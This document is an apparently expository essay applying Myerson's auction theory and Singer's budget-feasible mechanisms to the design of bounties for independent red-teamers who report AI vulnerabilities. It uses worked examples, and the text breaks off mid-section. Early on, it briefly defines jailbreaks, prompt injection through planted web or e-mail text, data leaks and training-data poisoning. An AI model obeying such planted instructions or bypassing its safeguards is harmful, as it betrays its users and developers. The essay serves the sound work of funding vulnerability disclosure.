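# Paying independent red-teamers for AI vulnerabilities: when Myerson's monotonicity condition makes honest reporting dominant

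## Why an outside tester might withhold, delay or overprice a finding

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. AI companies do much of this with their own staff and contractors, but an independent red-teamer who finds a way past a model's safeguards can often report it to the company for payment. The AI industry adopted this practice from software security.

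Bounties for AI flaws are fairly new. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed them for bias and safety problems because outsiders had too little incentive to report these problems and no formal process for doing so. An early OpenAI trial drew more than 1,500 submissions for prizes totalling $20,000, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 40% offered money for valid reports, 16% ran a programme that accepted reports without paying, and 36% had no public channel for reports.

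A developer that buys findings in this way does not know what a reporter (an independent red-teamer who holds, or may hold, a finding) has found, how long ago, or the lowest payment the reporter would have accepted. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for dealing with people who know more than the rule-maker, solves part of this problem exactly. A theorem that Roger Myerson published in 1981 identifies the buying rules under which a seller can never gain by naming a false price.

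### What counts as an AI vulnerability

A finding is a reproducible vulnerability in a model or in the system built on it. A familiar kind is the jailbreak, where a user gets past a safeguard and the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model reads an outside text, such as a web page or an e-mail, and follows an instruction in that text as though it came from the user. A data leak exposes information to someone with no right to it, for example by showing one customer's files to another. Rarer kinds include extracting a copy of the model and poisoning its training data.

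Developers do not value all AI vulnerabilities equally. Among the policies that mention AI vulnerabilities, Piao and colleagues found that all nine that addressed unauthorised access to data accepted it, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection, 3 of 11 for jailbreaking and 1 of 7 for hallucination. These counts are small, but companies also gave reasons. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and Meta excluded behaviour that nobody can reproduce consistently. A reporter with an ordinary jailbreak may therefore face an official price of zero, though some developers run separate programmes for the most powerful jailbreaks.

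Flaws are hard to reproduce in systems whose output varies from one attempt to the next. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that a report on a model's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Without them, "it leaked the data" could mean that the leak happened every time or once in a thousand tries.

### Bounties and prize contests

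A posted bounty is a fixed sum that the developer announces in advance for any valid finding of a given class. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes these bounties as usually staying open for months or years and paying only for the first valid report of each flaw. The reporter knows the amount but not whether someone else has already claimed it.

A prize contest runs for a limited time and divides a fixed pot by rank or score, so the payment for a finding depends on what other contestants submit. Real events often combine this with a payment for each finding. Pwn2Own, a live hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro, pays cash for each successful demonstration and also ranks contestants by points. Its May 2026 event in Berlin had separate categories for coding agents and other AI products, and paid $1,298,250 for 47 findings.

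Reporters respond to the size of rewards. In July 2024, Google raised its bug rewards by up to 200% for the highest-impact findings. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the increase redirected experienced researchers and attracted strong new ones. Low rewards therefore presumably leave some findings unreported.

### What else a reporter can do with a finding

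A tester's simplest alternative to reporting a finding privately is to publish it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that many people already look for safety failures in AI models and share them on Twitter. They get attention and reputation in return.

Outside testers can also sell a finding. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who won at Pwn2Own in 2009, told an interviewer that "vulnerabilities have a market value" and that it made no sense to work hard on one and then give it away, OSNews reported. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) cites a price list for undisclosed software flaws that runs from $5,000–$30,000 at the bottom to $100,000–$250,000 at the top. Buyers of these flaws include police forces and intelligence agencies as well as criminals. The prices are old and are for conventional software, so they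 apply only loosely to AI findings.

A tester can also save a finding for a contest. Miller found two flaws in Apple's Safari browser and prepared the easier one for the 2008 Pwn2Own contest. He "sat on the issue", in the words quoted in CGISecurity's *Browsers hacked in seconds in Pwn2Own contest* (2009), until the next contest, where the other flaw, by then more than a year old, won him $5,000 and a laptop. Saving a flaw is risky because it loses its value if the company repairs it first. In 2026 Pwn2Own ran out of room and closed its entries early. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that dozens of researchers whom the organisers had turned away then published their findings or sent them to the companies, which put the accepted contestants' unused findings at risk.

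The last alternative is to develop the finding further. At the same Berlin contest, one researcher earned $175,000 by combining four flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser, none of them catastrophic alone, into a complete escape from its protections. Reporting the first flaw on the day it was discovered would have meant giving up part of that combination.

Longpre and Appel argue that many researchers withhold their findings because they fear legal action or cannot find anyone to report them to.

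### The reserve price

The reserve price is the least payment at which a reporter prefers disclosing a finding to every alternative use of it. It follows from the list above by subtraction. Disclosure costs the reporter the best alternative, plus the trouble of writing the report, and it brings some benefit of its own, such as public credit or the satisfaction of seeing the flaw repaired. So:

reserve price = value of the best alternative + cost of reporting − value of disclosure for its own sake

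In this invented example, a reporter has found a prompt injection in an AI agent. Publishing it at once would be worth $1,500 in reputation. The next contest offers $12,000, but the reporter sees a 50% chance that the flaw survives until then and a 60% chance of winning with it if it does, so waiting is worth $3,600. Two more weeks of work, which the reporter values at $2,200, would give a 40% chance of a version worth $15,000, for a net value of $3,800. A broker would pay $9,000, but this reporter refuses to deal with brokers, so the best alternative is the extra work. The reporter also wants $500 for writing the report but values the credit at $300, which makes the reserve price $4,000.

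A colleague with the same finding and fewer scruples would have a reserve price of $9,200. The developer cannot tell the two apart from the finding, so the reserve price is private information. Some people have a reserve price of zero or less, and unpaid disclosure programmes depend on their reports.

Hours already spent searching do not count toward the tester's reserve price, since they are gone whether or not the tester reports. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) includes search effort among the factors that shape a tester's valuation, but that effort properly belongs to the earlier decision of whether to search at all. Other uses of a finding raise the reserve price only to the extent that disclosure rules them out. Ozment points out that a tester can report a flaw, collect the reward, and still sell the flaw to attackers until it is repaired. That sale does not raise the reserve price, and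 no purchase price can prevent it, so he suggests holding back part of the reward in case attacks appear before the repair. Similarly, if a flaw works on several companies' models, reporting it to one developer leaves it usable against the others.

### The possible misreports

A reporter who wants more than an honest report would bring has several ways to try for it.

| Misreport | Example |
|---|---|
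| Overstating the price | A reporter who would accept $4,000 insists on $7,000. |
| Hiding a finding | A reporter with three ways past a safeguard sends in one and keeps two. |
| Delaying a finding | A reporter finds a data leak in March and holds it for a contest in May. |
| Splitting a finding | One flaw that appears in three products goes in as three reports. |
| Using false names | A reporter who has reached the limit on submissions opens a second account. |
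| Inventing or exaggerating a finding | A report describes a one-in-a-thousand output as if it happened every time. |

Under a posted bounty, a reporter has little room to overstate their price, because nobody asks for it. A reporter whose reserve price exceeds the bounty doesn't submit the finding, and any haggling is over the severity rating. Overstatement matters where the developer negotiates or invites quotations.

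Delay is better documented, and some reward schemes encourage it. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a reward that starts low and grows until someone claims it. In Ozment's illustration, it starts at $100 and rises by a dollar a day. A tester under such a scheme wants to report before rivals do, but "not too early", as *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) puts it. Ozment adds that testers could agree to wait until the reward reached some minimum.

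Invented and worthless reports have become the most visible problem because language models now write them in bulk. Oyama and colleagues list how platforms that run bounties for companies have responded. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam, Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports is paid, and Bugcrowd permanently bans people for mass submission. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026. Many of these reports are probably careless rather than dishonest, but the developer has to read them either way.

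A developer can try to reproduce a report and so catch an invented finding, but it cannot inspect findings that a tester has withheld. The best hint of how many findings testers might withhold comes from the researchers whom Pwn2Own turned away, including one group that had 86 vulnerabilities ready.

### Dominant strategies and equilibrium

Suppose the developer asks the reporter to name a price. The reporter's private type is the information that affects the reporter's choice and is known to the reporter but not the developer. In the simplest case, it is a single number, here $4,000. A buying rule determines which disclosures the developer buys at any named prices, and with what probability. A payment rule determines how much the developer pays. Together, these rules form a direct mechanism, in which the reporter's only move is to state a type.

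Write *r* for the true reserve price, *p* for the price the reporter names and *q* for the prices that other reporters name. If *x*(*p*, *q*) is the probability of purchase and *t*(*p*, *q*) the payment, then the reporter's gain over keeping the finding is

*t*(*p*, *q*) − *r* · *x*(*p*, *q*)

This is the usual payoff for a seller, payment minus cost. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) uses it for people who sell creative work to a platform and who alone know their own costs.

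Suppose a tester would accept no less than $4,000 for a finding, and the developer will pay whatever the tester asks, up to a secret ceiling of $6,000. Honestly asking $4,000 gains the tester nothing, while asking $5,900 gains $1,900, so the tester has an incentive to guess high. But a guess of $7,000 prevents a sale that would have suited both sides. If the developer instead pays the full ceiling whenever the asking price is at or below it, the honest price gains the tester $2,000, and no other price gains more. If the ceiling were $3,000, the honest price would mean no sale and no loss, while asking $2,500 would sell the finding for $3,000, a loss of $1,000.

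Honesty under the second payment is a dominant strategy, a choice at least as good as every other whatever the other reporters do. In symbols, for every *r*, *p* and *q*,

*t*(*r*, *q*) − *r* · *x*(*r*, *q*) ≥ *t*(*p*, *q*) − *r* · *x*(*p*, *q*)

*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) gives the same definition for bidders in general. The inequality is weak, so when honesty is dominant a reporter never gains by lying but doesn't always lose by it. For example, a reporter who names $5,000 when the ceiling is $6,000 does exactly as well as an honest one.

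Equilibrium is a less demanding standard than dominance because honesty only has to be best when the others behave as expected. Suppose two reporters hold different findings and the developer will buy only the cheaper one, paying the winner the midpoint between the winner's own price and $10,000. One reporter's honest price is $4,000, and she expects her rival's price to be equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $10,000. If she names $4,000, she wins 60% of the time and is paid $7,000, for an average gain of $1,800. This is the most she can expect from any price; naming either $3,000 or $5,000 would bring $1,750. But if she learns that her rival will name $9,000, she still gains $3,000 by naming $4,000, while she would gain $5,450 by naming $8,900.

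Paying the winning reporter the rival's price removes the incentive to overprice, and the reporter doesn't have to guess what the rival will ask. Suppose supplying the finding costs the reporter $4,000. If the rival asks $9,000, the reporter gains $5,000 at any winning price. If the rival asks $3,000, an honest price of $4,000 loses the sale without losing money, while undercutting the rival wins the sale at a loss of $1,000.

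Making honesty a dominant strategy is a large practical advantage for AI bounties. If honesty is only an equilibrium, reporters need roughly correct beliefs about one another, and a public programme is open to an unknown number of strangers. Bugcrowd reported a 334% rise in its queue over three weeks, so even a well-informed guess about the competition can be out of date within a month.

If a developer can achieve an outcome through a procedure in which every reporter has a dominant strategy, then by the revelation principle it can achieve the same outcome through a direct mechanism in which honesty is dominant. In the direct mechanism, each reporter states their type, and the developer carries out the strategy that type would have chosen in the original procedure.

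### Where the theory comes from

No paper seems to have applied Myerson's theorem to the reserve price of someone who holds a vulnerability. Guo and colleagues come closest, using his monotonicity condition and payment formula for the sale of an exploit, but in their model the buyers hold the private values. The buyers also hold the private values in Guo, Yang and Babar's *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020), where they share the cost of a bug and the model takes that cost as given. Ozment treated the finders as sellers with private valuations and used auction theory to improve Schechter's rising reward, but did not ask when naming an honest price is a dominant strategy. For AI specifically, Rehse, Valet and Walter's *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* proposes rewards that increase with harm and novelty, and validators separate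 from the red-teamers, but derives no conditions for honesty.

The rest of the analysis has to draw on literatures that mostly developed separately. Auction theory covers prices. Research on evidence studies people who can hide proof but cannot fabricate it, much like a reporter with several reproducible findings. Research on contests covers effort and timing when people compete for a prize. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), which models a public bug search where the organiser plants a bug of its own, belongs partly to this group. The bug-bounty literature itself focuses on how hard people search and for which side. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models a race between ethical and malicious hackers in which only the first discoverer wins, and *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* examines how a bounty draws some hackers away from attacking. In both papers, the company sets the reward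 without hackers naming a price.

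## Monotone buying rules and the payments that make an honest price dominant

When a developer asks reporters to name their prices, most combinations of a buying rule and a payment rule reward some kind of lie. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) identified the combinations that do not, for a seller with one object and several possible buyers, but it required honesty only to be an equilibrium. Archer and Tardos's *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* proved the dominant-strategy version for sellers who each have one private cost, as a reporter with a single finding does.

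### The theorem

Hold the other reporters' prices fixed at any values at all, so that the chance of purchase *x*(*p*) and the average payment *t*(*p*) depend only on the price *p* that one reporter names. Let *H* be the highest reserve price a reporter could have. Honesty is a dominant strategy if and only if two conditions hold whatever the other prices are:

1. The buying rule is monotone: naming a higher price never improves a reporter's chance of selling.
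2. The payment is *t*(*p*) = *p* · *x*(*p*) + ∫ₚᴴ *x*(*z*) d*z* + *k*, where *k* does not depend on *p*.

The first term of the payment covers what an honest reporter loses on average by selling the finding. The integral is the area under the buying curve to the right of the named price. When *k* is zero, this area is the reporter's whole rent, the amount received above the reserve price.

The developer can choose any *k* and can let it vary with the other reporters' prices. If *k* is zero, an honest reporter never loses on average by taking part. A positive *k* would pay anyone who submits a finding, whatever price they name. A negative *k* works like an entry fee and keeps away reporters whose rent is smaller than the fee. Archer and Tardos add a condition for cases without a highest reserve price, which is that the area under the curve must be finite. Otherwise, no payment can both keep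 reporters honest and protect them from loss. A developer can meet this condition by refusing every price above some cap.

The direction is reversed for buyers, whose chance of winning must never fall as their bids rise (Brown University lecture notes, 2025).

### Proof

Let *r* be a reporter's true reserve price and *s* any other price. If honesty is dominant, a reporter whose reserve price is *r* cannot gain by naming *s*, and a reporter whose reserve price is *s* cannot gain by naming *r*:

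*t*(*r*) − *r* · *x*(*r*) ≥ *t*(*s*) − *r* · *x*(*s*)

*t*(*s*) − *s* · *x*(*s*) ≥ *t*(*r*) − *s* · *x*(*r*)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

(*s* − *r*)(*x*(*r*) − *x*(*s*)) ≥ 0

So if *s* is the higher price, it cannot have the higher chance of purchase. This holds for any payments, so no payment scheme can make an honest price dominant under a buying rule that isn't monotone.

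For example, a developer might suspect that expensive findings are the serious ones, and buy 30% of the time at a named price of $3,000 but 80% of the time at $8,000. A reporter whose reserve price is $3,000 would give up another $1,500 on average by naming $8,000, because the chance of selling rises by 50 percentage points. To stop that reporter from exaggerating, the average payment at $8,000 can be at most $1,500 higher than at $3,000. But a reporter whose reserve price is $8,000 would save $4,000 on average by naming $3,000, so the average payment at $8,000 has to be at least $4,000 higher. No payments can meet both conditions. Archer and Tardos make the same argument with two rectangles under a rising curve. A developer that wants to favour serious findings therefore has to judge seriousness from the findings themselves rather than from the prices.

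The same inequalities also determine the payment. Write *U*(*r*) for an honest reporter's gain, *t*(*r*) − *r* · *x*(*r*). When *s* is higher than *r*, the inequalities rearrange to

(*s* − *r*) · *x*(*s*) ≤ *U*(*r*) − *U*(*s*) ≤ (*s* − *r*) · *x*(*r*)

A reporter whose reserve price is a dollar lower gains about *x* dollars more, because that reporter could report the higher price and keep the extra dollar whenever the sale went through. If we divide the range from *r* to *H* into equal steps and add up the inequalities, the upper and lower totals differ by at most the width of one step, because *x* can fall by no more than 1 over the whole range. As the steps shrink, both totals approach the area under the curve of *x*, so *U*(*r*) = *U*(*H*) + ∫ᵣᴴ *x*(*z*) d*z*. Adding back *r* · *x*(*r*) gives the payment formula, with *k* equal to *U*(*H*).

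It remains to show that the two conditions are sufficient. Under the payment formula, a reporter who names a price *s* above the true *r* does worse than an honest one by

∫ᵣˢ (*x*(*z*) − *x*(*s*)) d*z*

Under a monotone rule, the loss from naming a price *s* above *r* is never negative, because every *z* between *r* and *s* is at or below *s*. The loss from naming a price *s* below *r* is ∫ₛʳ (*x*(*s*) − *x*(*z*)) d*z*, which is also never negative, because every *z* in that range is at or above *s*.

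Malakhov and Vohra (2004), in *Single and Multi-Dimensional Optimal Auctions*, prove a version for a finite list of types, where sums replace the integral. They show that if nobody gains by claiming to be the next type up or down, nobody gains by a larger lie either. A proposed rule is therefore fairly easy to check when prices come in whole dollars, because it is enough to compare neighbouring types.

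### An example with uncertain purchase

Let reserve prices lie between zero and $10,000, and let the chance of purchase fall steadily with the named price, *x*(*p*) = 1 − *p*/10,000. At $4,000 the chance is 60%. The first term of the payment is $4,000 × 0.6 = $2,400. The area to the right is a triangle with a base of $6,000 and a height of 0.6, which comes to $1,800. So the average payment is $4,200, and the rent of a reporter whose reserve price is $4,000 is $1,800. Other prices would bring that reporter less:

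| Price named | Chance of purchase | Average payment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 70% | $4,550 | $1,750 |
| $4,000 | 60% | $4,200 | $1,800 |
| $5,000 | 50% | $3,750 | $1,750 |
| $9,000 | 10% | $950 | $550 |

Small lies cost little here. Misstating the price by $1,000 loses $50, and the loss grows with the square of the error.

The example also shows that smaller steps in the proof give tighter bounds on the rent. The inequalities place the rent between $1,500 and $2,100 with steps of $1,000, and between $1,799.70 and $1,800.30 with steps of $1.

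To run this rule, the developer could draw a secret ceiling at random between zero and $10,000, buy if the named price is at or below the ceiling, and pay the ceiling. A reporter who names $4,000 then sells 60% of the time at an average of $7,000, so the expected payment is again $4,200. The ceiling is the threshold payment, the highest price the reporter could have named and still sold. Any monotone rule is equivalent to some lottery over ceilings, so threshold payments always satisfy the formula. An honest reporter also never loses on any single draw under these payments.

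### Different payments, same average cost

Once the developer has decided when to buy, it can choose only *k* in the formula. This is the revenue-equivalence identity. Myerson derived it as a corollary for auctions, where the seller's average revenue depends only on who gets the object in each case and on the payoffs of bidders with the lowest possible values. When a developer buys findings, the reporters with the highest possible reserve price correspond to those bidders.

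In the earlier example, two reporters compete to sell one finding, and each rival's price is equally likely to fall anywhere up to $10,000. Under the midpoint payment, a reporter who wins with an honest price of $4,000 gets $7,000. If the developer pays the rival's price instead, the winner still gets $7,000 on average, since that is the average of the rival prices above $4,000. If the developer pays the winner's asking price, the same reporter asks for $7,000 in equilibrium. All three methods cost the developer the same on average, so paying reporters only what they ask for saves nothing once they raise their prices.

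### The posted bounty as a step

A posted bounty of *b* dollars corresponds to a very simple buying rule. The chance of purchase is 1 for every reserve price up to *b* and zero above it, so the curve is a single step. For a price *p* below the step, the formula gives

*t*(*p*) = *p* + (*b* − *p*) = *b*

The named price cancels out, so the developer needn't ask for it. An ordinary bounty already makes honesty about price dominant, and no redesign can improve on it in that respect. A schedule with a different bounty for each severity class is a set of steps, one for each class, provided the reporter can't influence the class.

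A developer that pays whatever the reporter asks, up to a secret ceiling of $6,000, has the same monotone buying rule as a developer with a $6,000 bounty. It fails the theorem's conditions only because its payments rise with the named price instead of staying at $6,000.

The payment formula differs from a fixed bounty only when a purchase depends on the prices that reporters name, as it does when they compete for a limited number of purchases or a limited budget. With a single finding and an unlimited budget, the buyer only has to choose the size of the bounty.

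### The developer's best bounty

Suppose the developer values a finding at $12,000 and considers every reserve price between zero and $10,000 equally likely. A bounty of *b* brings in the finding with probability *b*/10,000 and leaves the developer 12,000 − *b*, for an average profit of

(12,000 − *b*) · *b*/10,000

The profit is highest where 12,000 − 2*b* = 0, which gives a bounty of $6,000. The developer then makes $3,600 on average, compared with $3,500 at a bounty of $5,000 or $7,000.

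The best bounty is only half the developer's value because a higher bounty also goes to reporters who would have accepted less. Raising it from $6,000 to $6,100 adds one percentage point to the chance of a purchase, and each purchase at that price nets the developer $5,900, so the average gain is $59. But the developer also pays $100 more in the 60% of cases where it would have bought anyway, which costs $60 on average, slightly more than the gain.

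The virtual cost of a reserve price includes this effect:

virtual cost = *r* + *F*(*r*)/*f*(*r*)

Here *F*(*r*) is the probability that a reserve price is *r* or less, and *f*(*r*) is the density of reserve prices at *r*. The fraction is the extra rent that the developer must pay cheaper reporters to be able to buy from this one too. In the example it equals *r*, so the virtual cost is 2*r*, and the developer should buy when 2*r* is at most $12,000. Belloni, Lopomo and colleagues (2018), in *Budget-Constrained Procurement*, use the same quantity to find the best way to buy from competing suppliers when the buyer's budget is not a constraint. If the buyer is equally uncertain about each supplier and values the good highly enough, it buys from the supplier with the lowest price and pays the second-lowest price.

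If the developer knows the distribution of reserve prices, it can't do better than a take-it-or-leave-it price by haggling or holding a lottery. Myerson shows that such a price is best with a single bidder, and the argument carries over to a single reporter.

A $6,000 bounty is best for the developer, but it turns away 40% of reporters, all of whom hold findings worth more to the developer than to themselves. *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the buyer's utility, which is value minus payments, from welfare, which is value minus the sellers' costs. Payments are only transfers when calculating welfare, so raising the bounty to $10,000 would increase welfare by $1,600 on average. If the developer's $12,000 value for a finding leaves out harm to users, the bounty it calculates for itself is also too low. Counting another $8,000 for that harm would raise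 its best bounty to $10,000.

For this method to work directly, virtual cost has to rise with the reserve price, a condition economists call regularity. This condition can easily fail for vulnerabilities. Suppose brokers offer between $8,000 and $9,000 for a certain kind of jailbreak, and 80% of reserve prices are spread evenly over that range. The other 20% belong to people who refuse to deal with brokers, and are spread evenly between zero and $8,000. Virtual cost rises to $16,000 just below a reserve price of $8,000 and drops to $8,250 just above it. A developer that values the jailbreak at $12,000 and buys whenever virtual cost is lower than that would buy at reserve prices up to $6,000, refuse between $6,000 and $8,000, and buy again above $8,000. That rule isn't monotone, so no payment could make honesty dominant. Myerson's remedy, now known as ironing, averages virtual cost over a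 range around the drop so that the rule becomes monotone. In this example, the developer then posts a bounty of $9,000, which every reporter accepts.

The method can also recommend offering people different prices for the same finding. If the developer knew that hobbyists' reserve prices were spread evenly from zero to $4,000 and professionals' from $4,000 to $10,000, its best offers would be $4,000 to hobbyists and $8,000 to professionals. Myerson found the same kind of discrimination in optimal auctions, which sometimes pass over the highest bidder. Different prices would look unfair in a public bounty, and a hobbyist could try to pass as a professional.

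### Dividing a fixed pot

Prices matter more when the money is limited. Suppose a developer has $60,000 and five reporters each hold one finding. The findings are distinct and equally valuable, and the reporters' reserve prices are $5,000, $8,000, $12,000, $18,000 and $25,000. The developer wants to buy as many findings as possible but doesn't know the reserve prices.

Choosing the cheapest findings is monotone, but the payments that keep people honest may cost more than the pot. Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, solved this problem with a rule that takes the payments into account from the start. The developer sorts the named prices from lowest to highest and compares each with an equal share of the pot:

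| Rank | Named price | Pot divided by rank | Price within the share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| 2 | $8,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| 3 | $12,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 4 | $18,000 | $15,000 | No |
| 5 | $25,000 | $12,000 | No |

The last "yes" is at rank 3, so the developer buys the three cheapest findings. It pays each of the three reporters the smaller of an equal share of the pot ($20,000) and the next price on the list ($18,000). So each receives $18,000, and the developer spends $54,000.

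None of the three can gain by naming a different price. A reporter who names any price below $18,000 still sells the finding for $18,000, and one who names a price above it falls behind the fourth person on the list and loses the sale.

The reporters who miss out can't gain either. The one whose reserve price is $18,000 could win by naming $14,000, but there would then be four winners, each paid a $15,000 share. That is $3,000 less than this reporter's finding is worth elsewhere. The reporter with the $25,000 reserve price could also win $15,000 by naming a lower price, but would lose $10,000.

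Singer notes that the mechanism breaks down if the developer ignores the next price, as it would by dividing the whole pot and paying each winner $20,000. Suppose the third reporter's reserve price were $19,000 instead of $12,000. An honest price would lose to the rival at $18,000. Naming $17,000 would win, and a payment of $20,000 would leave the reporter $1,000 ahead. Under Singer's rule the payment would be $18,000, so the same lie would lose the reporter $1,000.

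Paying each winner their own asking price has the opposite problem, because it rewards reporters for overstating. If everyone were honest, the developer would spend only $25,000 on the three findings, but the winners would gain nothing. The reporter with the $5,000 reserve price could have asked for $17,900 and still won. If all three winners asked for that much, the developer would spend $53,700, almost as much as under Singer's rule. If one of them guessed too high and asked for $18,500, the developer would pass over that finding and buy one with a higher reserve price.

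Reporters also have to guess what others will do if the developer divides a pot equally among all valid findings without asking for prices. The reporter with the $18,000 reserve price would gain $2,000 by submitting if two others did but lose $3,000 if three others did, so neither submitting nor staying away is a dominant strategy for that reporter.

### What a limited pot costs

A developer that knew the reserve prices could have bought four of the five findings for $43,000. Singer proves that a developer using his rule always buys at least half as many equally valuable findings as one that knew the reserve prices. No deterministic rule that makes honesty dominant and stays within a fixed budget can guarantee more than half. His proof uses two reporters who each ask for slightly more than half the budget, say $31,000 out of $60,000. The developer has to buy from one of them, or the rule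 would guarantee nothing. If that reporter's price falls to $1,000, monotonicity requires the developer to still buy from this reporter, and the threshold payment is at least $31,000, so there isn't enough left for the other. A developer that knew the reserve prices could buy both findings for $32,000.

This worst case depends on individual findings being expensive relative to the budget. Eden and colleagues report that later rules guarantee about 63% of the best possible value when each purchase is small compared with the budget.

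Singer extends the rule to findings of unequal value. Suppose the developer assigns severity points itself and has a pot of $60,000. Three reporters ask $15,000 for a 3-point finding, $8,000 for a 1-point finding and $24,000 for a 2-point finding. The developer considers the findings in order of price per point, lowest first. It accepts a finding if the price is no more than the finding's share of the pot, which is its points divided by the total points accepted so far, including its own. The first two findings qualify, but the third is rejected because its share would be only $20,000. The developer then pays the first two reporters the third finding's price per point, $12,000, so they receive $36,000 and $12,000. The developer has to assign the points because a reporter who could influence them could gain by inflating them, even with an honest price.

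Overlapping findings, such as several jailbreaks that a single repair would stop, are harder to handle because the value of each depends on what else the developer buys. Singer found a randomised rule for this case, but his analysis guarantees less than a hundredth of the best possible value. Later work has improved that guarantee.

Findings that are valuable only in combination are worse still. Suppose two reporters each hold half of an attack, each with a reserve price of $1,000, and neither half is worth anything alone. Any rule that guarantees a fraction of the best possible result must buy both halves whenever the prices fit within the $60,000 pot. If one reporter asks for $1,000, the other could ask for up to $59,000 and still sell, so the threshold payments would total $118,000. Singer proves that no fixed-budget rule that makes honesty dominant can guarantee any fraction of the best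 result in such cases.

With a fixed budget, a developer who requires honest reporting to be dominant can also do worse than one who requires only that it be an equilibrium. Belloni and colleagues study a buyer who wants up to a certain number of units from suppliers with uncertain costs. If the budget would cover the full order at the lowest possible cost but not at the highest, the buyer does better on average with the best equilibrium rule than with the best dominant one. Outside that range, the two rules do equally well on average.

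Singer's rule places no value on leftover budget. A developer that can use that money elsewhere cares about value minus payments, and Eden and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee any fraction of the best possible result on that measure without knowing how reserve prices are distributed. Even with a single reporter and a value of $12,000, the reserve price might be just above whatever lower price the developer posts. A developer that knows the distribution can post a set of prices that secures at least a fifth of the best possible result without ever exceeding the budget.

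### Spreading purchases among reporters

A developer may not want to buy only from the cheapest reporters, since a varied pool of red-teamers is likely to find a wider range of flaws. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) studies a similar problem in blockchain networks, which need many independent suppliers of computing work. One of its rules gives each supplier a share of the work that falls smoothly as the supplier's price rises. This makes the rule monotone, so Myerson's payments make honesty dominant.

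Those payments can be large. Suppose two reporters name $4,000 and $8,000, and the developer buys one finding, choosing each with probability proportional to 1/price². The cheaper reporter sells 80% of the time. Because the buying curve never reaches zero, the area under it is large, and the developer pays an average of about $15,500 in total. If it refuses all prices above $10,000, the total falls to about $8,600. Always buying the cheaper finding at the rival's price would cost $8,000, so with the cap, sometimes buying the more expensive finding adds about $600.

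Garimidi and colleagues also caution that, under their rule, a supplier can gain by bidding under several names, and people may not recognise that honesty is their best strategy. They cite experiments and field studies in which bidders failed to play the dominant strategy even in second-price auctions, which are much simpler. A posted bounty is easier for the reporter, who only has to decide whether the sum is enough.

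### Assumptions behind the result

The theorem describes each reporter by one number. A reporter with three findings may have a different reserve price for each, and can also choose which findings to show, so an honest price for one finding doesn't imply that the reporter has disclosed all three.

The reserve price must also be private in the strong sense that learning what others know would not change it. Myerson distinguishes uncertainty about preferences from uncertainty about quality. A reporter who refuses to deal with brokers has an unusual preference, and a rival's price would not change it. But if a rival offers a similar jailbreak at a very low price, the reporter may conclude that the flaw is easy to find and will soon be worthless elsewhere. The reserve price then depends partly on what the rival knows, and the reporter can't state it correctly without that information.

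Honest reporting is dominant even when reserve prices aren't independent. The proof holds the other prices fixed and never uses their distribution, so a developer with mistaken beliefs about reserve prices may choose a poor bounty but doesn't give anyone a reason to lie. Independence matters for the claim that the developer can't do better. When values are correlated, Myerson shows in an example that an auctioneer can take the bidders' entire gain by making them bet on one another's values. Reserve prices for AI findings are probably correlated, since many reporters could sell to the same brokers. But honesty in his example is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, and the auction also has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim low values.

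Myerson also assumes that people care only about average gains. This assumption matters if the developer makes a single average payment whether or not it buys. With threshold payments, honesty is best whatever the ceiling turns out to be, so reporters have the same reason to be honest however cautious they are.

The theorem assumes that each reporter makes one report, under one name and at one time. It doesn't cover a reporter who can wait for a better offer, or two people who have the same finding.

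Finally, the developer must be bound by its rule. Belloni and colleagues explicitly assume that the buyer can commit to any feasible procedure. A reporter who honestly names $4,000 tells the developer the lowest payment they would accept. If the threshold payment is $18,000 but the developer can still renegotiate, the reporter has good reason to name a higher price from the start.

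## Complete disclosure when findings can be hidden but not invented

A reporter who is honest about their price for one finding can still hide others. Besides their reserve prices, reporters privately know how many findings they have and how serious each one is. A developer can deal with this additional private information only because it can examine what reporters submit, so they can leave out a working exploit but can't invent one.

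### Why a claim of severity is worth nothing by itself

Suppose a developer pays $2,000 for a mild flaw and $15,000 for a severe one, and takes the reporter's word for which it is. Every reporter will say "severe". No cleverer payment schedule can solve this problem, although the payment formula solved a similar one for prices.

Prices can separate reporters because those with different reserve prices rank the same offers differently. Suppose one offer gives a 30% chance of selling and an average payment of $2,000, while another gives an 80% chance and an average payment of $4,000, with both averages including cases where no sale occurs. A reporter whose reserve price is $3,000 prefers the second offer, gaining $1,600 on average instead of $1,100. A reporter whose reserve price is $8,000 prefers the first, losing $400 on average instead of $2,400.

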